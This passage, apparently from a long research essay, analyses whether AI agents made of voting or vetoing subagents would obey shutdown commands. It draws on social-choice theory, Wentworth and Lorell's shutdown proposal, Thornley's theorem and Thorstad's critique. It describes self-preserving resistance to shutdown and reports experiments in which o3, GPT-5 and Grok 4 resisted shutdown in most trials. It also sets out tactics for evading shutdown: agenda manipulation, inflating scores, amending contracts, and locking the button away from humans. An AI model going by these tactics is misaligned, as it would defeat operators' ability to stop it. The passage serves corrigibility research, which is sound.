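options, where the brackets mean rounding up. Freixas and Kurz (2017), in *Bounds for the Nakamura number*, trace this formula to work from the 1970s by John Ferejohn and David Grether and by Bezalel Peleg. If two of three votes are enough, the formula gives 3, so three options can form a cycle. If a change needs three of four votes, it gives 4, so three options cannot.

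MacIver (2017) describes how a fourth option can bring the cycle back. One subagent ranks STOP > SAVE > FINISH > CONTINUE, and each of the other three rankings moves the first option of the previous one to the end. Three of the four subagents then prefer STOP to SAVE, SAVE to FINISH, FINISH to CONTINUE, and CONTINUE to STOP. Someone who can add options can therefore undo the protection against cycles. Only unanimity prevents cycles for every number of options, and it gives each subagent a veto.

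To see what a higher threshold does to a shutdown command, suppose a designer adds a second deference subagent to the original three and requires three of four votes for any change of plan:

| Change of plan | In favour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CONTINUE to STOP | Both deference subagents | Fails |
| STOP to CONTINUE | Task, verification | Fails |
| CONTINUE to FINISH | Both deference subagents, task | Passes |
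| FINISH to STOP | Both deference subagents, verification | Passes |

The cycle is gone, and STOP is the only option that no proposal can replace. The agent stops if its default is STOP, but if the default is CONTINUE, a direct proposal to stop fails. The deference subagents could try proposing FINISH first and then STOP, but a task subagent that looks ahead will see that STOP comes next and vote against FINISH.

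The deadlock between STOP and CONTINUE results from preventing the cycle. Freixas and Kurz consider rules under which the same groups of voters can win on every pair of options. They show that if such a rule prevents cycles over three options and gives nobody a veto, the voters can be divided into two camps so that neither can win, in which case the default stands.

A high threshold therefore protects shutdown only if the default is to stop. The designer could make STOP the default whenever a shutdown command arrives, so the subagents would need three votes to keep the agent running. If the default stays CONTINUE, any two subagents that want to carry on can block a direct proposal to stop. Giving one deference subagent two votes produces the same totals as adding a second deference subagent. It also lets that subagent veto any change, because the other two together have only two of the three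 votes needed.

If the options are points in a space, the necessary threshold rises with the number of dimensions. Greenberg (1979), in *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives*, proved that in $m$ dimensions an unbeaten point exists for every profile of convex and continuous preferences if and only if the number of votes needed for a change is greater than

$$\frac{m}{m+1}\,n$$

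When subagents vote on running time and computing power, a rule that prevents cycles requires more than two thirds of the votes. That means all three subagents in a committee of three, or three in a committee of four. A third issue raises the threshold to more than three quarters, so a committee of four would have to be unanimous.

Crès and Tvede (2025), in *Existence of majority equilibria with non-ordered preferences*, illustrate the problem with a vote on how to divide a cake. Whatever the division, everyone but one person can gain by taking that person's share. They also cite a result by Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff that a 64 percent threshold is enough in any number of dimensions if voters' preferences are related in a certain way and their characteristics follow one of a broad class of smooth distributions. A large electorate may meet these conditions, but three or four subagents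 are too few to form such a distribution.

### Giving one subagent the last word

A designer might keep majority voting for everything else and let the deference subagent alone decide between STOP and CONTINUE. Suppose the other two subagents both rank CONTINUE > FINISH > STOP, while the deference subagent ranks STOP > FINISH > CONTINUE. Under plain majority voting, there is no cycle and CONTINUE wins. With the deference subagent's special power, the results are:

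| Vote | Who decides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| STOP or CONTINUE | Deference alone | STOP |
| CONTINUE or FINISH | Majority | CONTINUE |
| FINISH or STOP | Majority | FINISH |

The safeguard has created a cycle where the committee had none, which gives power to whoever sets the order of the votes. If the first vote is between FINISH and STOP, FINISH wins and then loses to CONTINUE, so the agent ignores the shutdown command. As the proof of Arrow's theorem implies, the agent's ranking cannot stay consistent if the safeguard's power is limited to one pair of options.

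The cycle disappears if the deference subagent decides every vote between STOP and another option. As long as it ranks STOP first, no option can beat STOP. The remaining options may still form a cycle, but the agent stops, so that cycle doesn't affect its choice.

Even this wider power can produce a cycle if the deference subagent ranks STOP between two other options. Suppose the agent can also SAVE its work, and the deference subagent ranks SAVE > STOP > CONTINUE. SAVE then beats STOP, and STOP beats CONTINUE. If the other two subagents prefer CONTINUE to SAVE, CONTINUE beats SAVE and completes the cycle. It is safer to ask the deference subagent first whether to stop, and to let the committee vote on the other options only if that subagent says no.

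The agent then depends entirely on the deference subagent. The verification subagent cannot object if the deference subagent accepts a forged command, and the committee keeps working if the deference subagent misses a genuine one. The deference subagent also has this power only once the command arrives, so the other two subagents could vote earlier to block the channel that carries commands to the agent, or to replace the deference subagent with one that never wants to stop.

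### Drawing a ballot at random

When subagents vote on values, Ngo prefers to draw one ballot at random and follow it. The agent then doesn't compare options by majority, so majority preferences can't form a cycle.

According to *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (Lederer, 2025), Gibbard's 1977 work implies that, among voting rules that may use chance, this method is the only one that treats voters alike, always picks an option if everyone ranks it first, and never rewards lying, whatever the voters' utilities.

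The drawback is that the outcome depends on luck. If only the deference subagent names STOP, the agent obeys one time in three. If the verification subagent also names STOP, the agent still disobeys one time in three. Repeating the draw makes shutdown more likely, because an agent that has stopped does not vote again. With one ballot in three for STOP, the chance that the agent is still running after ten draws is $(2/3)^{10}$, or less than 2 percent. However, repeated draws also make it more likely that a subagent that wants to stop for no good reason will shut the agent down.

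Lederer studies a less random version, which picks an option for certain if all but $k$ voters rank it first and draws a ballot otherwise. With three subagents and $k=1$, two first places for STOP are enough to stop the agent. Let $u(1)$, $u(2)$ and $u(m)$ be a voter's utilities for its first, second and last choices. Lying never pays for voters with

$$u(1)-u(2)\;\ge\;k\,\bigl(u(2)-u(m)\bigr)$$

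In other words, they must like their favourite much more than their second choice. The task subagent in the earlier scoring example does not, since it gives FINISH 10 points, CONTINUE 6 and STOP 0. If the three subagents honestly name STOP, FINISH and CONTINUE, each option has a one-in-three chance, and the task subagent expects 5.3 points. If it names CONTINUE instead, CONTINUE has two first places and is certain to win. The task subagent then gets 6 points, and the chance of an immediate stop falls from one in three to zero.

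A voting rule could pick the Condorcet winner if there is one and draw at random only if there is not. Lederer shows that with three options, no voter can gain by lying under this rule if each voter's second choice is exactly halfway between its first and last in utility. With four or more options, under a mild symmetry condition on the utilities, no rule that always picks the Condorcet winner can prevent voters from ever gaining by lying.

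### Bargaining before the draw

A deference subagent with one ballot in three may be able to raise its chance of winning above one in three by making deals with the others. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, recommend combining random ballots with bargaining for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. They use Nick Bostrom's idea of a *moral parliament*, in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is. The delegates negotiate and then vote, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.

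In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She gives 40 percent credence to a theory that counts only human welfare and favours the pie. The other 60 percent is divided among three theories that object to pork, one of which also objects to clams. Few delegates would put the curry first, but none strongly objects to it. Newberry and Ord expect it to win, because every faction wants to keep the options it strongly opposes out of the draw.

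With only two options, there may be nothing to negotiate. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, analyse such deals with the *Nash bargaining solution*. This picks the outcome $x$ that maximises

$$\prod_i \bigl(u_i(x)-d_i\bigr)^{p_i}$$

where $u_i(x)$ is what party $i$ gets, $d_i$ is what it would get if negotiations failed, and $p_i$ is its weight. They prove that if two parties want opposite things, only two options exist, and failure would give each party its worst result, the solution is a lottery with the same odds as a random ballot. A deference subagent with a third of the weight, facing two others that both want to continue, gets STOP a third of the time.

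A third option can change the result. In one of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, each side values its own favourite at 1, the other side's favourite at 0 and a compromise at 0.7. Suppose the compromise is FINISH and the subagents' weights are again one third and two thirds. The random ballot gives a product of about 0.53, while FINISH gives 0.7, more than any other lottery among the three options. All the subagents gain if they agree to vote for FINISH. The deference subagent expects 0.7 instead of 0.33, but the agent now never stops immediately.

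To get STOP itself, the deference subagent would have to offer something in return. Greaves's *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty* gives an example with two decisions, in which each of two theories has much more at stake in one decision than in the other. Each gives way on the decision that matters less to it and ends up with 9 points out of a possible 10. A deference subagent could similarly trade its votes on how the agent does its work for votes for STOP. This only helps if the other subagents want those votes and keep their side of the deal when a command arrives.

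Bargaining also gives subagents a reason to make threats. For example, the task subagent could threaten to vote for an option the others hate unless they abandon STOP. Bostrom's outline, reproduced in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, stipulates that delegates do not blackmail each other and leaves open who sets the agenda. Both gaps matter when the delegates are strategic subagents.

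Newberry and Ord suggest avoiding unlucky draws by letting the delegates believe that a lottery decides the outcome, while the option with the most votes actually wins. That is possible in an imaginary parliament, but a subagent with access to the agent's code could discover the trick. The trick also brings back majority cycles, as Newberry and Ord acknowledge with an example of three theories whose rankings form a cycle like that of the original three subagents.

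Other lotteries rely less on chance without hiding anything. *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus* (Heitzig and Simmons, 2020) proposes MaxParC, a method in which voters can make their approval of an option depend on how many others approve it. MaxParC draws a ballot at random and picks the option with the most overall approval among those that voter approves. If everyone gives a compromise at least some conditional support, it is certain to win. In more than 2.5 million simulated decisions, results under MaxParC were about 60 percent as random as those under a plain random ballot, measured by entropy.

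Heitzig and Simmons note that lotteries are fair on average over many decisions, but that few people would toss a coin to decide which of two newlyweds will rule the household. Shutdown commands are more like that decision than an everyday one, because they are rare and a single bad draw could do serious harm.

### Adding up scores

Picking the option with the highest total score prevents cycles, but subagents can gain by misreporting their scores, as in the earlier scoring example. Suppose the task and verification subagents only slightly prefer continuing to stopping:

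| | STOP | CONTINUE |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | 10 | 0 |
| Task | 8 | 10 |
| Verification | 8 | 10 |
| Total with honest scores | 26 | 20 |
| Total if task and verification score STOP at 0 | 10 | 20 |

Under *range voting*, the agent stops if its subagents score honestly, because the deference subagent's strong preference outweighs the other two's weak ones. If those two exaggerate their scores, the agent continues. The deference subagent can't exaggerate in response, since it already uses the whole scale. Heitzig and Simmons therefore group range voting with majority rule when voters are strategic.

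Removing the limit on scores makes things worse, because the subagent that reports the largest number wins. Without a limit, even honest scores can cause trouble. Newberry and Ord discuss people who multiply each moral theory's scores by how likely they think the theory is, then add up the results. A theory on which killing an insect is as bad as killing a human could then dominate their decisions even if they think it very unlikely. Similarly, a task subagent that assigned an enormous value to finishing its task could prevent shutdown even if its scores had very little weight.

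A designer can rescale the scores so that each subagent's best option counts as 10 and its worst as 0, or so that all subagents' scores vary equally. The rescaled scores then depend on which options are available. If someone adds an option that the deference subagent detests, that subagent's scores for STOP and CONTINUE move closer together, and it loses influence over the choice between them. Scaling each subagent's scores over a fixed list of situations would prevent this, but the designer would have to choose the list.

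In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred at least one version of adding up scores to bargaining. In the published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, they call it an open question which is better. Their comparison concerns moral theories, so it leaves out a problem with subagents, which might lie about their scores if an engineer can't calculate the scores without asking them.

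### Subagents that cannot compare every pair

Subagents may also have *incomplete preferences*, which means that they cannot compare some pairs of options. Crès and Tvede show that this can make majority voting stable. In their model, a voter who does not strictly prefer a proposal to the current plan votes for the current plan. In the original example, a single gap in one subagent's ranking is enough to break the circle:

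| Subagent | Pair it cannot compare | Majority that disappears | Option that nothing beats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference | FINISH and CONTINUE | FINISH over CONTINUE | CONTINUE |
| Task | CONTINUE and STOP | CONTINUE over STOP | STOP |
| Verification | STOP and FINISH | STOP over FINISH | FINISH |

Which option is stable depends on which subagent has the gap in its preferences. If the task subagent cannot compare CONTINUE with STOP, STOP becomes stable. If the deference subagent ranks STOP first but cannot compare the other two options, CONTINUE becomes stable.

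For plans that are points in a space, Crès and Tvede measure incompleteness by an angle. Take all the plans that a voter strictly prefers to the current one, and enclose them in a cone with its tip at the current plan. Let $\alpha$ be the angle between the cone's axis and its side. Complete preferences can require an angle of 90 degrees, and a voter who can compare fewer plans may need only a narrower cone. In $d$ dimensions, an unbeaten plan exists if every voter's preferences fit into cones with

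$$\alpha<\arcsin\sqrt{\frac{d+1}{2d}}$$

The limit is 60 degrees in two dimensions and stays above 45 degrees however many dimensions there are.

The proof uses the fact that any two majorities share a member. If one majority prefers plan $y$ to the current plan and another prefers plan $z$, some voter prefers both. Both plans then lie in that voter's cone, so the angle between them, as seen from the current plan, is less than $2\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is below the limit, all the plans that could win a majority therefore lie on one side of the current plan. A known theorem then implies that at least one plan is unbeaten.

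The necessary gaps can be small. For three voters in two dimensions, Crès and Tvede calculate that it is enough if voters are unsure of each plan's position by about 7 percent of its distance from their ideal point. A voter who wants to be certain of an improvement then supports a new plan only if it is more than about 13 percent closer to that point than the current one.

This would stop the agenda setter in the earlier example, where three ideal points formed a triangle with sides of length 1. The starting plan was 0.58 from each ideal point, so a new plan would have to be less than 0.50 from two of them to pass. No plan can be that close to both, because they are 1 apart, so the setter's first proposal would fail.

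However, the committee becomes stable because its undecided members support the current plan. If the agent is still working when a shutdown command arrives, those members help keep it working. As with a high threshold, a designer who wants the agent to stop would have to set shutdown as the current plan as soon as the command arrives.

### Two out of three sensors

Engineers have long used majority votes to shut down industrial plants. In a *two-out-of-three* system, three sensors measure the same thing, such as the pressure in a tank, and the plant shuts down if at least two of them report that it is past the limit. Suppose each sensor gives the wrong answer with probability $p$, independently of the others. The vote is wrong if two or three sensors are wrong, which has a probability of

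$$3p^2(1-p)+p^3=3p^2-2p^3$$

If each sensor is wrong 10 percent of the time, the vote is wrong 2.8 percent of the time. This applies to both missed and needless shutdowns.

The vote works because all three sensors measure the same thing and none of them gains from a particular result. If a task subagent that always votes to keep running replaces one sensor, the agent stops after a genuine shutdown command only if both remaining sensors are right. With the same error rate of 10 percent, both are right 81 percent of the time, so the vote fails 19 percent of the time, almost twice as often as a single sensor. If two of the three voters always vote to keep running, the agent never stops.

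The benefit of voting also depends on how independent the subagents' errors are. Three sensors with the same manufacturing fault can fail together, and so can three subagents that learned the same mistake from the same training data. If all three are always right or wrong together, the vote is no better than one of them alone.

A designer could still use two-out-of-three voting for questions that have a correct answer, such as whether a shutdown command is genuine. Three separately built checkers could vote on that question, and the agent could stop automatically if at least two judged the command genuine. The subagents that care about the task would then have no vote on whether to obey.

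## Formal models of shutdown in agents made of subagents

Researchers who model shutdown with subagents have mostly given each subagent a veto instead of a vote. This prevents majority cycles but creates other problems.

### Committees that must agree

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth described a committee of two members who are choosing a pizza and must both agree to any change. One wants pepperoni, with or without mushrooms, and the other wants mushrooms, with or without pepperoni. They will swap a plain cheese pizza for one with either topping, and swap that for a pizza with both. But they will never swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom pizza, or the reverse, because one of them always objects. The committee's preferences are therefore incomplete, and when choosing between these two pizzas, it keeps the one it has.

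The committee's preferences can't be circular, because it accepts a change only if at least one member is better off and none is worse off. If a series of such changes led back to the first pizza, some member would have to prefer that pizza to itself. An outsider therefore can't use the committee as a money pump.

Wentworth also argues the converse, that a unanimity committee can represent any acyclic preferences over a finite number of options. The method places each option in a space with one dimension for each member, so that the agent prefers B to A exactly when B is higher in every dimension. The smallest number of dimensions that works, and so the size of the smallest possible committee, is called the *order dimension* of the preferences, which is two in the pizza example.

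Such a committee's behaviour depends on its history, which is a drawback for shutdown. The original three subagents, like the oligarchies described earlier, would never agree on a change, so an agent that was running when the shutdown command arrived would keep running.

A reader of *Why Subagents?* asked whether a majority or plurality of subagents might decide, rather than requiring unanimity, for example when they choose what enters the global workspace, which in one theory of consciousness broadcasts information to the whole mind. The reader thought that unanimity suited a unified mind better than the minds of people who often act against their own judgment. Another commenter replied that some subagents are strong enough to block a particular decision, and that the mind looks like a unanimity committee if you count only those. The commenter admitted that this was "a little handwavy".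 It is also hard to test, because an observer can always explain a decision by saying that the subagents who lost were too weak to count. If minds do use majorities, the argument that their preferences can't be circular no longer applies.

### Contracts that complete the committee's preferences

In 2023 Wentworth changed his mind about these committees. *Why Not Subagents?* argues that subagents with vetoes can gain by making contracts with each other, and that these contracts turn the committee into an agent with a single, complete ranking. The researcher Nate Soares had suggested the argument to him, and Wentworth returned to it when the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed using incomplete preferences to make agents easier to shut down.

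The example is again a pizza, which John and David have to share. Each gives every topping a utility:

| | Sausage | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Anchovy | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| David | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Random offers arrive to replace John and David's current pizza, and either of them can veto an offer. John blocks the change from mushroom to anchovy, and David blocks the change from anchovy to pepperoni. But both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so before any offers arrive they can sign a contract in which John gives up the first veto and David the second.

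This might be a bad deal for one of them if one kind of offer is more common than the other. Suppose giving up John's veto would move 10 percent of outcomes from mushroom to anchovy, while giving up David's would move 20 percent from anchovy to pepperoni. They can solve this by tossing a coin when they sign, so that David gives up his veto only on heads. On average, anchovy then gains 10 percent of outcomes and loses 10 percent, so the net effect is to move 10 percent from mushroom to pepperoni. John and David each gain 0.1 points.

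The trick works whenever preferences are *strongly incomplete*, meaning that for some options A, B and C, the agent prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of them. In this example, A is mushroom, B is pepperoni and C is anchovy. If there is no such triple, a utility function can represent the preferences. *Why Not Subagents?* concludes that only agents with utility functions are stable, because all other agents have a reason to change themselves.

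The argument is informal, and the post lists several gaps:

- The subagents plan ahead when they sign the contract, but not when they accept or refuse offers. The post suggests that a designer or a training process might choose the contract for them.
- If they do plan ahead throughout, the value of a pizza depends on what they can still swap it for. This changes with time and new information, so the contract would need to be a policy and not a fixed ranking.
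- They must agree on how likely each offer is. If they don't, there may be no coin that both find fair, although they could perhaps bet on their disagreement instead.
- They must also reach a deal, and bargaining can break down.

If the argument holds, a designer can't rely on vetoes to keep an agent's preferences incomplete. The argument doesn't carry over directly to majority voting. With the original three subagents, any two can agree on an option, but the third can always offer one of them something better. For instance, if the deference and verification subagents agree on STOP, the task subagent can offer CONTINUE to the verification subagent. Such a committee settles on a contract only if something prevents its members from breaking it.

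### Two subagents and a button

In *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, Wentworth and Lorell (2024) try to use vetoes to design an agent that obeys a shutdown button, doesn't manipulate it, and builds only machines that do the same. Soares and colleagues had been unable to achieve all three at once.

In this model, the agent acts twice. It takes a first action, the operators either press the shutdown button or don't, and the agent sees whether the button was pressed before taking a second action. The agent contains a work subagent, whose utility function $u_1$ rewards normal work, and a shutdown subagent, whose utility function $u_2$ rewards shutting down. If the two subagents can't agree on an action, the agent takes a default action.

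The subagents also reason differently about the button. They maximise, respectively,

$$\mathbb{E}[u_1 \mid do(\text{unpressed}),\ \text{observations}] \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}[u_2 \mid do(\text{pressed}),\ \text{observations}]$$

The symbol $do$, from the mathematics of causation, means that the subagent treats the button's state as fixed from outside and unaffected by anything in the world. The work subagent therefore plans as if the button is certain to stay unpressed, and the shutdown subagent plans as if it is certain to be pressed.

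Wentworth and Lorell make three claims about this agent, the third with the least confidence.

The subagents first bet all their influence on whether the button will be pressed. Each acts as if it were certain to win, so it agrees to let the other take over if it loses. The shutdown subagent therefore has full control after the button is pressed.

Second, the agent keeps its options open before the press, because its first action must be at least as good as the default for both subagents. Suppose it can build a helper:

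| First action | Value to work subagent | Value to shutdown subagent |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0 | 0 |
| Build a helper that ignores the button | 10 | −5 |
| Build a helper that obeys the button | 9 | 1 |

The shutdown subagent vetoes the disobedient helper, so the agent builds the obedient one.

Third, the agent doesn't manipulate the button, because neither subagent thinks it can. This rules out the coin-toss trick in Soares and colleagues' example, where an agent gains from an arm that presses the button on tails. Here, the work subagent treats the button as unpressed even on tails, so it gains nothing from the arm.

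One critic thought that the subagents would still conspire to control the button. Suppose there are three equally likely scenarios. In one, the operators press the button, and in another they don't, and both subagents get 0 points in either case. In the third, the agent gains control of the button, which gives the work subagent 6 points and the shutdown subagent −6. The subagents must decide in advance whether to press it in that scenario. With ordinary conditional probabilities, the results are:

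| Plan for the third scenario | Work subagent, given no press | Shutdown subagent, given a press |
|---|---|---|
| Press | 0 | −3 |
| Don't press | 3 | 0 |

A critic objected that both subagents would choose not to press, so they would agree to manipulate the button. The reply was that $do$ is not an ordinary conditional probability. Each subagent applies its fixed button to all three scenarios, so neither believes that the plan affects the button. The critic accepted this reply.

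### What the vetoes and false beliefs cost

A harder objection is that an outsider who knows that buttons go down when people press them could win bets against an agent that plans as if they don't. One suggested repair was to add a third subagent that has accurate beliefs and cares only about winning money on the agent's internal bets. Nobody in the discussion could say whether this subagent would give the agent a reason to influence the button.

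The agent might also refuse good investments. Suppose an action loses 1 point now and gains 10 points in every later step. The shutdown subagent is sure that the agent will stop before any of those gains arrive, so it might veto the action. The reply was that the two subagents have different utility functions, so an action that lowers one subagent's utility need not lower the other's. The veto is then avoidable, but only if someone designs a shutdown utility function that doesn't count the initial loss.

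The default action has a similar problem. Wentworth and Lorell would like it to be "do nothing", which is fairly safe. But a subagent that wants the agent to shut down may be satisfied with doing nothing, and would then veto every other action. They therefore need a shutdown subagent that prefers some activity to the default.

Wentworth and Lorell also want the work subagent to have most of the bargaining power, so that the agent is useful before anyone presses the button. A commenter pointed out that each subagent could threaten to veto everything unless it got an equal share. Vetoes that only sometimes succeed would reduce this threat, but also the protection against disobedient helpers. Another commenter thought that each subagent would have a reason to destroy the other to remove its veto before anyone pressed the button. Wentworth and Lorell assume that subagents negotiate and don't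 break out of the arrangement, and list this as an unsolved problem.

The most serious gap is that the agent may not keep the button usable. The shutdown subagent would not veto removing the button, since it acts as if the button will be pressed anyway. The agent also does not try to keep the operators alive. Both subagents do want an accurate reading of the button, because each expects the reading to favour it. A critic suggested that they might therefore lock the button in a vault full of sensors, where the agent would still respond to it but no human could get near enough to press it.

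Wentworth and Lorell present their proposal as a way past some old obstacles, not as a full solution. It shows that an agent can have a reason to keep the machines it builds obedient without having a reason to press the button. Both results depend on the vetoes and on the subagents' unusual way of planning.

### Replacing the vetoes with a majority

To cover a button that operators can press at any time, Wentworth and Lorell use one subagent for each possible time of the first press, plus one for "never". The subagent for time $T$ maximises

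$$\mathbb{E}[u_2 \mid do(\text{unpressed before } T,\ \text{pressed at } T),\ \text{observations}]$$

and each subagent still has a veto. They don't consider what would happen under majority rule. The analysis below extends their model and is not a result they published.

Suppose the operators can press the button at hour 1, 2, 3 or 4, or never. Each of the first four subagents wants the agent to work until its own hour and then stop, and the fifth wants it to work throughout. Suppose also that they vote every hour on whether to stop, without any contract:

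| Time | Votes to stop | Votes to continue | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 1 | Hour-1 | Hour-2, Hour-3, Hour-4, Never | Continue |
| Hour 2 | Hour-1, Hour-2 | Hour-3, Hour-4, Never | Continue |
| Hour 3 | Hour-1, Hour-2, Hour-3 | Hour-4, Never | Stop |

If the operators press the button at hour 1, the subagent for "pressed now" loses by four votes to one, and the agent runs for another two hours. If they never press it, the agent still stops at hour 3. The agent ignores the button in both cases because no subagent's vote depends on whether it is really pressed. The majority vote does not cycle here, since the possible stopping times lie on a line and the median subagent's choice wins.

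The result also depends on what the shutdown subagents want. If they only care about being off, four of the five vote to stop at the start, and the agent never does any work.

The subagents could vote on a contract that makes the agent stop at whichever hour the operators press the button. All five would approve, because each expects to get what it wants. But a majority can amend the contract later. Preparing for a safe stop at any given hour takes some computing time before the work begins, so dropping one of the four hours from the contract saves resources. The subagent for that hour loses 10 points. The other four gain 1 point each from the saving and lose nothing, because they treat a first press at that hour as impossible.

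| Hours at which the agent obeys | Hour-1 | Hour-2 | Hour-3 | Hour-4 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 4 | −10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3, 4 | −9 | −9 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | −8 | −8 | −8 | 3 | 3 |
| None | −7 | −7 | −7 | −7 | 4 |

The contract in each row beats the one above it by four votes to one, and the first beats the last by the same margin, so the five contracts form a majority cycle. An agenda setter that wants the agent to ignore the button can propose the four deletions and then end the session before anyone proposes to restore the original contract.

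Foresight doesn't help the subagents if these are the only four votes. The last deletion would pass whatever happened in the earlier votes, and so would the third, the second and the first. The subagents know that four of them will end up worse off, but none can prevent it by voting differently.

Under the original rule, the subagent for each hour would veto the deletion of its own hour, so the agent would still respond to a button press that all the other subagents disregard. A designer who wants majority voting for other decisions would have to make this contract impossible to amend, and shutdown would then no longer be decided by vote.

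Vetoes become harder to manage as the number of subagents grows. One commenter on *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* noted that an agent would need exponentially many subagents if it had one for every possible instruction, rather than just one for every time the button could be pressed. Even if each subagent rarely used its veto, at least one would almost always do so. Another commenter replied that subagents for neighbouring times want nearly the same thing, so adding more times need not add much disagreement. That reply works for a shutdown button but not for unrelated instructions, such as baking a cake and building a power plant.

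### Shutdown theorems that assume consistent preferences

Thornley's 2024 work on the shutdown problem includes a theorem about agents that can influence a shutdown button. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, restates and criticises it. The agent has three choices. It can LEAVE the button alone, try to PREVENT a press, which makes one less likely, or PRESS the button itself, which makes one more likely. Thornley makes six assumptions about the agent:

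1. Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
2. Its preferences are transitive.
3. It prefers a higher chance of something better.
4. It doesn't mind shifting probability between outcomes it considers equally good.
5. It plans by backward induction.
6. It doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what follows.

Under these conditions, an agent will reliably choose PREVENT if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press to what it expects to happen after one, and it will choose PRESS if it has the opposite preference.

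A committee with a majority cycle violates the second assumption, so the theorem doesn't cover it. This is no reason to think the committee is safer. If there are only two possible outcomes, the theorem's conclusion still holds for the committee, because every subagent that prefers to keep running also prefers a lower chance of the shutdown button being pressed.

With three possible outcomes, the agenda can affect how the subagents vote on the button. Suppose pressing it makes the original three-subagent committee STOP. If the subagents expect to CONTINUE without a press, the task and verification subagents vote for PREVENT. If they expect to FINISH instead, the deference and verification subagents vote for PRESS. Their expectations depend on who will set the agenda later, so a faction that controls a future vote can change whether the agent tampers with its button today.

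Thorstad questions whether the theorem shows that dangerous agents would be hard to shut down, even if their preferences are consistent. The theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. A dog may prefer eating something disgusting to dropping it, but still drop it when its owner says so. Thorstad gives two reasons why a request could have a similar effect on an artificial agent. First, the request is evidence that continuing to run might lead to disaster, so the agent may come to expect a worse outcome from doing so. Second, an agent that respects people's wishes will care whether it tampered with the button after someone asked it not to, which contradicts the sixth assumption.

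This reply assumes that the agent cares about human preferences or about the harm that people are warning it of. Thorstad argues that anyone who denies this has to defend the denial, because the theorem doesn't establish it. In a committee, the request also has to persuade a majority of the subagents. In the original example it would change no votes, since neither the task subagent nor the verification subagent has a reason to trust or heed it.

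Experiments give Thorstad's point some support. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave language models a series of maths problems and told them that asking for another would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 percent of the time. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. According to Thorstad, researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. Clear requests evidently matter a lot, though these tests involved unfinished maths problems rather than catastrophes.

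Thornley proposes giving up complete preferences. An agent would have preferences only between courses of events of the same length, so it wouldn't care how long it runs. Wentworth's method turns such an agent into two subagents, each with a veto. One always prefers longer runs, the other always prefers shorter ones, and both use quality to choose between runs of equal length, so they agree only when the lengths are equal. Their combined preferences are strongly incomplete, so the argument in *Why Not Subagents?* applies, and the two subagents might gain by trading away their vetoes. Adding a third subagent and switching to majority voting would also undo the safeguard, because the third subagent could decide every disagreement about how long to run.

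Thorstad objects that this solution makes agents perform worse. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to collect coins in small grid worlds while choosing evenly between shorter and longer games. In one of Thorstad's examples, a button extends the game from two steps to five, and only the longer game leaves time to collect both coins. An ordinary agent learns to press the button every time, while an agent trained by Cullen and colleagues' method presses it only half the time, and would do the same if the longer game offered a thousand coins. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this drawback, which is justified only if agents would otherwise resist shutdown.

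### Agents that defer alone but not together

Even without a vote, subagents that would each defer to a human can refuse to do so as a group. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, extend a model that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017. In the original model, one agent can act, wait for a human's approval or switch itself off. It doesn't know the action's value $u$, which may be negative. The human does, but makes mistakes, and approves with probability

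$$\frac{e^{u/\beta}}{e^{u/\beta}+1}$$

where a larger $\beta$ means more mistakes. The agent is *corrigible* if waiting is at least as good, by its own estimate, as either alternative. If its beliefs about $u$ follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, Agrawal and colleagues prove that this happens exactly when

$$|\mu|\le\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

An agent defers if it is unsure enough about the action and the human is reliable enough. With $\sigma=\beta=1$, it defers as long as $\mu$ lies between −0.5 and 0.5.

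In a group of agents, an agent is *individually corrigible* if it would defer when all the others have switched off. The group is corrigible if two conditions hold. First, everyone waiting must be a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains by changing only its own choice. Second, in every equilibrium without random choices, each agent must find waiting at least as good as its alternatives.

Individual corrigibility carries over to the group if payoffs are additive, so that two actions together are worth $u_1+u_2$. Suppose agent 2 has acted and agent 1 waits. The human now chooses between both actions, worth $u_1+u_2$, and agent 2's action alone, worth $u_2$. The odds of approval are

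$$e^{(u_1+u_2)/\beta} : e^{u_2/\beta} = e^{u_1/\beta} : 1$$

which are the same as if agent 2 had switched off. Agent 2's action adds the same amount to each of agent 1's choices, so it doesn't affect which is best. The same holds if agent 2 waits, and for any number of agents.

Without additivity, this can fail. In an example from Agrawal and colleagues, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and a marketing manager can stop either one. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the result is worth $0.4u_1+0.6u_2$. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, with $\sigma=\beta=1$. Agent 1 then expects the following payoffs:

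| Agent 1's choice | If agent 2 switches off | If agent 2 launches |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 0.48 | −0.10 |
| Wait | 0.49 | −0.18 |
| Switch off | 0 | −0.48 |

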